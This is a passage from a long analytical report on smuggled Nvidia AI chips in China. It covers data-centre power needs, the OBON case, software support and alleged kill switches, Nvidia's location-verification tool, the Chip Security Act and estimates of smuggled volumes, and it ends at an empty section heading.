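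xAI's Colossus provides a check, since the figures for it from Pilz and colleagues come to 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Our estimate for H100s is 1.84, about 23% higher, so the numbers in the table are more likely to be too high than too low.

### Whether China has the power

China as a whole clearly generates enough electricity for smuggled chips. It uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of more than 1,100 gigawatts. A site with 100,000 H100s would add less than 0.02% to that. Even if all 1.6 million chips in Epoch AI's upper estimate of smuggling drew as much power as H100s, they would need about 3 gigawatts, or about 0.25% of China's average use.

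A particular owner may still be unable to get 184 megawatts at a particular address. A site of that size needs a high-voltage connection, transformers and a lot of cooling equipment, all of which take time to build. National totals also don't show how many finished halls have room to spare, or what local governments charge for electricity. A local government that wanted to promote Chinese chips could offer cheap power only to data centres that use them. An owner of smuggled Nvidia servers could still run them, but would have to pay full price for electricity.

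Construction is better evidence of what Chinese operators can obtain. The dozens of western Chinese data centres that Engadget describes, with room for 115,000 restricted chips, would need about 212 megawatts in total if all the chips were H100s. If the chips were split evenly among three dozen sites, for example, each site would hold about 3,200 chips and need about 6 megawatts. Sites of this size are much easier to supply than a single 212-megawatt site, but none could run a 10,000-chip training job by itself.

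China also has larger sites. Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre has roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents and draws around 240 megawatts if its chips use about as much electricity as H100s for the same computing power. That would be more than enough for 100,000 smuggled H100s. Alibaba is one of the largest companies in China, and a less well-connected owner might wait much longer for that much power. But 10,000 chips need only about 18 megawatts, which a serious data-centre company should be able to get.

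### Smuggled chips and legal chips

Power is probably less of a limit for a data centre with smuggled chips than for one with legal chips, because the owner is likely to run out of chips before power. Companies that can order as many chips as they can pay for run short of power first. Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main limit on the growth of the largest AI supercomputers, which would need 9 gigawatts by 2030 if current trends continue. Nobody is known to have built anything close to that size with smuggled chips.

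The newest smuggled chips also do more work with the same electricity than the Nvidia chips that China can buy legally. The strongest of those legal chips is the H200, according to Thomas in *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle*. An H200 server draws about as much power as an H100 server, so a 20-megawatt site could run about 10,900 H200s. The same site could run only about 7,600 smuggled B300s, but each has 3.54 times the peak performance of an H200, so together they would have about two and a half times the peak performance of the 10,900 H200s. Nvidia says its GB300 rack does five times as much work as H200-generation systems for the same electricity.

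Blackwell chips are more efficient than H200s, which gives a Chinese company with a fixed power supply another reason to want smuggled ones. Smuggled A100s and H100s don't have this advantage, because they are no more efficient than H200s. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the performance per watt of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has improved faster than their performance per dollar. This suggests that old chips become unattractive sooner where electricity is scarce than where money is scarce.

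Smuggling creates some difficulties with power that a legal buyer avoids. If servers arrive in small lots over many months, the owner has to pay for a large power connection long before using all of it, or risk having too little capacity for the later lots. An owner who puts each lot wherever there is space ends up with servers in several cities and can't easily join them into one cluster. An owner who wants to avoid attention may also hesitate to apply for a very large connection. These problems matter mainly for large training clusters.

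China may also need more power for data centres as offshore compute becomes harder to get. In November 2026 Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, after the US introduced new export rules, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Data centres in those countries had been powering and cooling many of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rented. A company that replaced those rented chips with smuggled ones in China would have to find the power there.

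### Whether OBON had room for its servers

Investigators can question a sale by checking whether the buyer has enough power capacity for the hardware, as the case of the Thai company OBON shows. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that about $2.5 billion worth of servers went through a Southeast Asian company on their way to China. Bloomberg's sources identified that company as OBON. Quartz (2026) noted in May that the indictment does not name OBON and that US authorities had not publicly accused it of wrongdoing. Engadget reports that officials have since said Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space the servers would have needed.

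We can roughly check their figure using server prices. In July 2025 a server with eight B200s cost about $500,000 in China, about 50% more than in the United States, according to Financial Times figures in Bug's *Milijardu dolara Nvidijinih čipova u Kini i nakon izvoznih kontrola*. That implies a US price of about $333,000, at which $2.5 billion buys 7,500 servers. We assume that a B200 server draws as much power as a B300 server, which slightly overstates its draw.

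| Basis of the estimate | Servers | Servers alone | With network and cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| US price, $333,000 | 7,500 | 109 MW | 157 MW |
| Chinese price, $500,000 | 5,000 | 73 MW | 105 MW |
| Colossus, 300 MW for $7 billion of hardware | – | – | 107 MW |

The indictment's total probably includes various kinds of server. Older servers draw less power, but they are also cheaper, so the same money buys more of them, which would partly offset the difference. All the estimates are near or above 100 megawatts, so the officials' figure is reasonable and may be low.

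That is a lot of power for Thailand, which has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. It also seems a lot for OBON, which registered in 2018 as a computer trader with 100 million baht (roughly $3 million) in capital and later announced plans to install Nvidia servers in a small data centre in Bangkok, according to Thairath. Prosecutors say that more than $500 million worth of the servers moved between April and mid-May 2025, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Running those servers in Thailand would have taken another 20 to 30 megawatts within about six weeks, which is a demanding timetable.

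Nvidia rejects the officials' criticism, saying that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". It added that start-ups can borrow against servers to get capital and data-centre space. On this view, a company might sensibly buy servers before finding a building for them.

Nvidia has a point, since young companies do order equipment before their buildings are ready. Siam AI, a Thai cloud company that OBON helped to set up, has also announced at least two computing facility agreements besides the Bangkok data centre, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). But Siam AI reportedly bought servers from several suppliers, so its plans don't show that OBON had somewhere to put $2.5 billion worth of servers.

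Waiting for a building is also expensive. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the performance of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubles about every 1.4 years in a number format common in AI. If a company left billions of dollars' worth of servers in boxes for a year, they would fall well behind newer ones. A growth plan could explain a gap of some months between delivery and use, but a seller should at least want to see the lease or the electricity contract.

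The US government had asked sellers to check this. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists it as a red flag if a data centre can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the chips. It advises sellers to ask for written confirmation and, ideally, to visit the site or send an independent auditor. But the guidance appeared on 13 May 2025, when much of the equipment had probably already been sold, and a red flag is a reason to ask questions rather than proof of smuggling. Nvidia's reply therefore defends its legal position more convincingly than it explains where OBON could have run the servers.

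### What power can reveal about a building

Power data is most useful for ruling out claims about how many chips a data centre can run. For example, a building with a 5-megawatt connection can't run 10,000 H100s. Measuring power use can also expose fake equipment, because 1,000 working H100 servers draw about 10 megawatts, while dummies draw almost nothing. Prosecutors allege that smugglers in the Supermicro case moved stickers from genuine servers onto dummies to mislead compliance officers. This might have fooled an inspector who only counted boxes and read labels.

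It is much harder to identify the chips in a building that does use a lot of power. A 20-megawatt site could hold about 10,900 H100s or 7,600 B300s, but it could equally hold Huawei's chips or ordinary cloud servers. Steady power use close to the maximum would suggest AI work, but it would not show who made the chips or how they reached China. Electricity bills also don't show whether the servers are working on one training job or thousands of separate tasks.

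Building plans are even weaker evidence because they describe what someone hopes to install. If the 800,000 servers that local media reported for the Shanghai site were all eight-GPU H100 servers, the site would need almost 12 gigawatts, more than ten times the power of Amazon's New Carlisle campus. The planners presumably meant mostly ordinary servers, and The Straits Times says the intended mix of hardware is unclear. Plans for liquid cooling are somewhat better evidence because they suggest very dense racks, but those racks could contain Chinese chips.

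Small amounts of smuggled hardware are almost impossible to detect in power records. The GB300 rack in Shanghai needs about 0.17 megawatts, including networking and cooling, which is less than 0.2% of a 100-megawatt site's demand. Bloomberg found the rack through a serial number in a loan document.

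## Whether the software works without the vendor and can be switched off

Nvidia writes most of the software that its chips need to train and run AI models. This software still runs on current smuggled chips that Nvidia does not support, but their owners get no expert help. There is no public evidence that Nvidia or the US government can switch off a smuggled chip remotely.

### What an owner can get without a contract

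| Layer | What it does | How an owner gets it | What an owner without support loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Starts each device and controls its basic functions | It comes on the hardware, with updates from Nvidia or the server's maker | Some updates, if the maker limits them to registered customers |
| Driver | Lets the operating system use the GPU | Free download | Help with faults |
| CUDA | Lets programs run their calculations on the GPU | Free download | Help with faults |
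| NCCL | Combines results from many GPUs | Free and open source | Help with tuning large clusters |
| DCGM | Reports on the health of the GPUs | Free and open source | Advice on errors |
| AI Enterprise | Provides tested versions of AI software | Paid licence for each GPU | The package and access to Nvidia's engineers |

Most AI software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. An owner can train a model with the five free layers and an open-source program such as PyTorch. AI Enterprise, the only paid product in the table, is a convenience for companies that want tested software and technical support.

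The licence for Nvidia's free CUDA software requires users to obey US export law, so the owner of a smuggled server may be breaking the licence by running the software on it. That could matter to a Chinese company with business in the United States, but the licence does not stop the software from working. Nvidia could also refuse to let Chinese users download new versions, but the copies they already have would keep working.

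Nvidia has also made more of its software public. It published the source code for part of its Linux driver in 2022 and made Run:ai, its platform for sharing GPUs between users and jobs, open source in October 2026. Engineers can study and change open-source programs without asking Nvidia, so they need its help less.

An owner probably depends on others more for firmware than for any other layer of the software. A working server does not usually need a firmware update, but an owner who can't get one may be stuck with a known fault.

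DCGM Exporter, a free program that publishes DCGM's health data over a network, recently had a security flaw that let outsiders crash it. Nvidia rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 for severity and published a warning on 28 July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). Nvidia fixed the flaw in a new version. An owner without a support contract could install that version too, but would need an employee who reads Nvidia's warnings.

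Nvidia will eventually stop updating its software for older chips, whoever owns them. CUDA 13, released in 2025, no longer supports the V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. If the A100, released in 2020, is also supported for eight years, new versions of CUDA will stop supporting it around 2028. A100s will still run the older versions, but their owners may be unable to use some new AI programs.

Owners of smuggled chips therefore mainly lose expert help, especially if they have large clusters and lack engineers like those at ByteDance and DeepSeek. Nvidia again ruled out service and support for smuggled systems in a March 2026 statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*, but it did not say that its software would fail to run on them.

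### The chips in China Telecom's network

Some of the best evidence that Nvidia's software runs on smuggled Blackwell chips comes from the security firm Lava, which found 32 B300s in China Telecom's network. Lava found them because Nvidia's monitoring program, DCGM Exporter, was sending out their health data without requiring a password. The program reads data directly from the GPUs and reports each chip's exact model, unique identifier, temperature, power use, memory use, errors and utilisation.

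In four scans between March and May 2026, Lava found more than 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations around the world. The scans did not specifically target smuggled chips. About 44% of the GPUs were in the United States, and some belonged to customers of well-known American cloud companies, so careless monitoring is common among legal owners too.

The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that Lava found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs, including the B300s, at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. Of these, 374 were Blackwell chips of four models, and about 86% of the Blackwell chips were in groups of eight, enough for 40 servers. Another 1,156 were RTX 4090s, powerful gaming cards that the US has restricted since 2023. The total is uncertain because Help Net Security reported only 1,967 for China two weeks earlier, and the reason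 for the difference is unclear.

If the 32 B300s were in China, their driver and monitoring software worked there without Nvidia's support, which would contradict the idea that unsupported chips can't run at all. But Lava warned that an internet address "is not definitive" evidence of location, because a connection can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere. It also said the finding did not establish any breach of export law.

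It is also unclear who owns the chips. Lava did not name the carrier in its post, and the link to China Telecom comes from The Information. China Telecom provides internet connections to other companies, so the chips may belong to one of its customers.

We also don't know what the chips were being used for. Nearly 60% of the GPUs in Lava's worldwide sample were idle when checked, though The Vanguard USA notes that this was only a snapshot. Even a busy chip could be running a model by itself to answer users' questions or training one with thousands of other chips, and health data from 32 chips doesn't show which.

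The unique identifiers may be more useful than the count. If Nvidia's records link them to serial numbers and sales, investigators could identify the chips' first buyers and ask them where the chips went next.

### The dispute over kill switches

At the end of July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, the weaker chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contained mature technology for "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" (Thubron, *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips*). It did not name the experts or explain how the technology worked.

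Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied about a week later that its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A backdoor is a hidden way into a device, and a kill switch is a way to disable it. Reber argued that building either into a chip would also help hackers. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quoted Nvidia as saying there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor".

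The accusation combined location tracking with a kill switch, but a chip can help to show where it is without anyone being able to switch it off. Experts quoted by Thubron said that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology needed for tracking, but this is not evidence that the chips have a kill switch.

Independent experts have given little support to the claim about remote shutdown. The security specialist Bruce Schneier reposted the accusation without giving his own view (Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). A reader's comment below his post quotes a news report in which Paul Triolo, a China technology expert at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said he was "skeptical" and pointed to the lack of detail. Another reader asked how a GPU could receive a shutdown command when it does not handle the computer's network connection.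 Neither the comments nor the regulator's announcement included a technical examination of the chip.

Both sides had reasons to say what they did. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and Nvidia would lose customers everywhere if they thought it could turn off their data centres. Still, Nvidia's denial is fairly credible. Chinese engineers have had years to examine its chips, and finding a kill switch would badly damage the company. The US government would also have had reason to use one on smuggled hardware, yet some banned chips in China have reportedly run for years.

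A hidden switch might still exist, since a government could save it for a crisis. A cautious buyer might therefore avoid relying entirely on Nvidia chips for important work. But the same worry applies to chips that Nvidia sold legally, not just to smuggled ones.

### Nvidia's location tool

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that can indicate which country a chip is in. It became part of Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring data-centre GPUs that Nvidia made generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a small program on each server, and the program sends information about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Timing helps to establish a chip's location, because messages between the customer's server and Nvidia's servers take longer when they are farther apart.

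Nvidia says the program can't change the server's settings, and has published the program's source code so that customers can check. The investment site Parameter reported that Nvidia also described the data as "read-only telemetry" and said the service could not disable chips remotely.

Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, as well as Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia does not list the A100's generation as supported. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Fleet Intelligence can also carry out attestation, in which the GPU sends digitally signed measurements of its state. Nvidia's service compares these with the expected values to confirm that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration.

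Nvidia has made the tool compulsory for some customers. In November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol before they could become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. At that point Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia said these customers can use the tool to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

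The tool can reveal smuggling mainly through missing chips. If a company in Malaysia bought 5,000 GPUs and can show auditors only 3,000, it has to explain what happened to the other 2,000. The auditors would not learn where those chips are, because owners of smuggled chips are unlikely to enrol them. Nvidia can require the tool for chips it has already sold to a legal customer, but this has little direct effect on chips already in China.

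Coverage is also limited. Nvidia said in November that the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs, which is about a third of Epoch AI's lower estimate of the number smuggled into China. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says that Nvidia gave no timetable for the new requirement and did not explain exactly how audits would check locations. It adds that a chip's location does not show who is using it over the internet.

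A more basic objection is that the customer controls the software. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) argue in *5G CATS* that this kind of monitoring relies on the operator's cooperation. Relying on cooperation is reasonable when an honest company wants to prove that it still has its chips, but it gives much weaker protection against a company that intends to resell them.

### The Chip Security Act and related bills

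The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would legally require some form of checking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip.

News reports differ on whether this means location tracking. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says the bill would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says the committee's version does not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown. The bill text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) explains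 the difference, because it allows the mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections, and lets the Commerce Department decide which to require.

The most demanding option is to have the chip send a signal when it connects, so that someone can work out its location. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September that this would also be the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Signals could continuously show the government whether the chips are still in the building, without anyone having to travel, whereas inspections would show this only on the day of the visit.

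The bill applies to exports, re-exports and transfers of chips within a foreign country. In practice, it would therefore not cover chips that smugglers have already taken to China, although it might cover a chip that is legally in Malaysia if its owner resold it. Even for new exports, the requirement might not take effect until a year after the bill becomes law.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who used to design chips, says that Nvidia's representatives reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not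 respond to requests to confirm it.

Foster's account is plausible because Nvidia has since released a tool that does much of what he describes. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes of location checks exist on H100s. It also complains that trade groups want proof the technology works worldwide before they will accept a law that would lead companies to deploy it worldwide. The Decoder reports that software experts told Reuters location checks need not make chips less secure. But a prototype tested on a few servers with cooperative owners doesn't show how many honest customers a worldwide system would wrongly flag.

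Industry executives also fear that compulsory tracking would discourage foreign customers. Trade groups say this would help Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The executives' fear is more believable because the Chinese regulator, in its complaint about the H20, cited American calls for tracking as a reason for suspicion.

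Rehman, who stresses that she has no legal training, thinks by contrast that the bill is too weak. She argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, and that the one-year deadline is too long. ZDNet Korea notes that the Commerce Department could also weaken the bill by waiving some of the rules to protect American competitiveness.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its prospects were good. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

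The related bills would not locate chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). These rewards might reveal more about chips already in China than any tracking system, because people who know about past shipments could report them.

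### Designs that could stop a chip

None of these bills would let the government turn off a smuggled chip, but in 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. According to Infobae, he now says he will propose next year that each advanced chip be required to verify a licence before it connects.

Researchers have proposed several ways to build such a check into hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one design in which thousands of small circuits on a chip each hold a "usage allowance" that falls as the chip calculates. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new licence. Each circuit would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would add at most 400 million transistors to the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%.

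The circuits would be small, but nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, that would happen between 2032 and 2034. The H100 already has counters that record how many calculations it performs, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, not to enforce a licence against an unwilling owner.

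Rajaraman and colleagues propose a system that would locate a chip and stop it from running. Each GPU package would contain a 5G radio, an encryption circuit and a lock that controls whether the chip can calculate. Every approved data centre would have its own 5G cell, run by a licensed phone company. A regulator would send the chip a message at a random time and measure how long it took to reply. If the reply was correct and fast enough, the chip would receive permission to run for a limited period, called a lease.

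The precision of the location check depends on how much the reply times of honest chips vary. A signal in optical fibre can travel about 100 kilometres and back in a millisecond, so each millisecond of variation adds about 100 kilometres of uncertainty. In the paper's simulations, reply times varied by 2.6 milliseconds, or about 260 kilometres, on a specially configured 5G network. On ordinary 5G they varied by about 39 milliseconds, or 3,900 kilometres, which is too imprecise to distinguish many neighbouring countries. The simulations used one device in an otherwise empty cell, so the variation might be larger in a real data centre.

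Legitimate chips would also sometimes fail the check. The paper sets the time limit so that this happens once in 1,000 checks. In an earlier design, a failed check permanently deleted the key that a chip needs to start up, so a legitimate chip checked hourly would lose its key after about six weeks on average. With a lease, the chip only pauses until it passes a check again.

Even short pauses could be a serious problem for legal training clusters. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, about ten would fail each round of checks, and the others would have to wait for them. Longer leases would help. If a chip paused only after failing two checks in a row, and failures were independent, a pause would occur somewhere in the cluster about once every 100 rounds. With hourly checks, that is about one interruption every four days, far less often than hardware faults interrupt training.

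The radio and lock have to be part of the GPU package from the start, so this system could apply only to future chips. The A100s, H100s and B300s already in China would keep running.

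## How many smuggled chips have arrived and how many work together

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of how many smuggled chips China has. It estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, with a 90% chance that the true amount is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly a third of China's AI computing power, and about as much as xAI had at the time. Many of the smuggled chips are faster than an H100, so the number of chips is lower, at about 466,000.

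These totals don't show how many of the chips work together. For example, 466,000 chips would fill about 58,000 eight-GPU servers. Those servers could each have a different owner, or they could form 46 clusters of 10,000 chips each.

### Chips that went missing outside China

Epoch AI estimates the same quantity in two ways and then combines the results. One estimate starts from "diversion", meaning chips that left the legal supply chain:

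1. Add up the known cases. Epoch AI lists twelve from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and news investigations, and leaves out attempts that are known to have failed. They come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Allow for chips that never reached China. In the Supermicro case, for instance, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the servers got there.
3. Allow for false or exaggerated reports, by assuming that about 80% of what remains is accurate.
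4. Divide by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect, which Epoch AI puts at about 25%.

We can roughly reproduce the result by using a middle value for each uncertain number. The second step reduces 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 191,000, and the third reduces that to 153,000. Dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000. Epoch AI instead runs a simulation that repeatedly draws the uncertain values at random, and gets a median of 530,000 with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

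Nobody knows the true detection rate. Epoch AI based its guess partly on estimates that authorities detect 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades, because catching one smuggler can expose all of that person's earlier shipments. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, though one of its notes says 10% to 60%. Our simplified calculation shows how much depends on this choice:

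| Share of smuggling detected | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 33% | 460,000 |
| 60% | 260,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

This range is almost as wide as that of Epoch AI's full simulation, so most of the uncertainty comes from a single number that nobody can measure.

The calculation also depends heavily on two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed (a cloud company in Singapore), which account for 89% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. The Megaspeed allegation is especially uncertain, and Epoch AI allows for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips having gone to China. With a 25% detection rate, our total would be about 430,000 H100-equivalents if none went to China and 790,000 if all did.

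Dividing every case by the same detection rate also assumes that undiscovered smuggling resembles the smuggling investigators found. Very large schemes may be easier to notice than small ones. If so, there are fewer undiscovered schemes on the scale of the Supermicro case than the method implies, and the estimate is too high.

But cases keep appearing. US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company, on 1 October 2026. They accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that he allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million in one order. At that price, $300 million would buy about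 1,070 servers, or 8,500 chips if each held eight. Epoch AI's list from April 2026 does not include the alleged shipments, which took place in 2023 and 2024. So the list was incomplete, as Epoch AI expected, though this case would add only about 3% to it.

### Chips on sale inside China

The other estimate starts from the number of vendors in China. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so vendors advertise, and reporters can count them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 vendors operated in 2024 and that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

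The middle values of these lopsided ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, or 118,000 chips a year. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle about 82% of the trade, which raises the total to about 144,000. For 2025, Epoch AI also allows for some much larger vendors, because the Financial Times reported that one company, Gate of the Era, sold nearly $400 million of chips in about three months. The full simulation gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

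This method is a useful check because it does not need the detection rate for diversion cases. But its inputs are also rough. Multiplying the lowest assumed number of vendors by the lowest sales per vendor gives about 8,000 chips a year, while the highest values give 1.8 million. Vendors may also exaggerate their sales to reporters, or sell chips to each other, which could cause the same chip to be counted twice.

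Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two simulations, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific amounts. Both sets of results include some very high values, which pull the averages up, so the combined median of 660,000 is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000. Averaging also narrows the range, but this is not fully justified because the two estimates partly rely on the same few news investigations.

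### Other estimates

Two earlier estimates came out somewhat lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2024 in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their work to 2025 in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in brackets:

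| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

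Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about which chips people smuggled. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes about 83% were H100s or H200s rather than older A100s, compared with about 67% in the CNAS estimate. For 2025, it assumes about half were Blackwell chips, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes.

The three estimates agree fairly well, but two of them draw on the third, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for estimating vendors' sales. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates contain that error.

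CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 GPUs and listings for separate cards averaged about 400. That implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. A stock that large would mean that sellers held most of a year's supply, so some were probably advertising chips they did not have.

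Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion worth leaving for China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the whole gap consisted of eight-GPU servers at about $280,000 each, it would represent roughly 91,000 chips, or a fifth of Epoch AI's total for those years. Malaysia is only one of several routes, so this estimate is consistent with a total of several hundred thousand. However, trade statistics often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling, and some of the servers may not have contained AI chips.

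The highest estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this into 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s by dividing it by each chip's rated power. But SemiAnalysis did not explain how it calculated the gigawatts. If it meant the power of whole sites, including servers, networks and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would supply only about 815,000 H100s or 570,000 B300s. That would be within Epoch AI's range, especially since SemiAnalysis published its estimate in November 2026 and may have counted most of another year's smuggling.

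### Whether Nvidia's half of one percent can also be true

These estimates don't necessarily contradict Nvidia's October 2026 statement that diversion amounts to "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases", because the figures measure different things as shares of different totals.

| Figure | What it counts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia: under 0.5% | Chips in recent court cases | Probably the "tens of millions" of GPUs in approved countries |
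| Epoch AI: about 3% | All smuggled computing power, including an estimate of undetected smuggling | The world's AI computing power |
| Epoch AI: about a third | The same | China's AI computing power |
| Epoch AI: about a quarter | Computing power in the known cases only | What China imported legally or made itself |

We can test Nvidia's figure by adding up some major cases. Prosecutors explicitly allege that $510 million of servers in the Supermicro case reached China, which is about 16,000 chips at the average price on Epoch AI's list. Lui's alleged shipments add about 8,500. A Texan businessman's company, Hao Global, adds 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, according to a plea deal. Taiwanese prosecutors say that another group got 74 B300 servers, containing 592 chips, into China. The total is about 27,000 chips, or 0.14% of 20 million GPUs, the smallest number that "tens of millions"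 could mean.

Including all $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case raises the total to about 91,000 chips, or 0.45%, so Nvidia's percentage may well be accurate. Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips would be 2.3% of the same 20 million. It is higher mainly because it includes smuggling that has not come to court, so both figures can be true.

Nvidia's conclusion that smuggling is "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's existing computing power is much harder to defend. A percentage of the GPUs in approved countries is irrelevant to that comparison. Epoch AI estimates that China has only about 10% of the world's AI computing power, so a small share of the world's chips can be a large share of China's. Even Epoch's lower estimate of 290,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a fifth of the Chinese total. Nvidia could be right only if most of the known allegations were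 false and little smuggling went undetected.

### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

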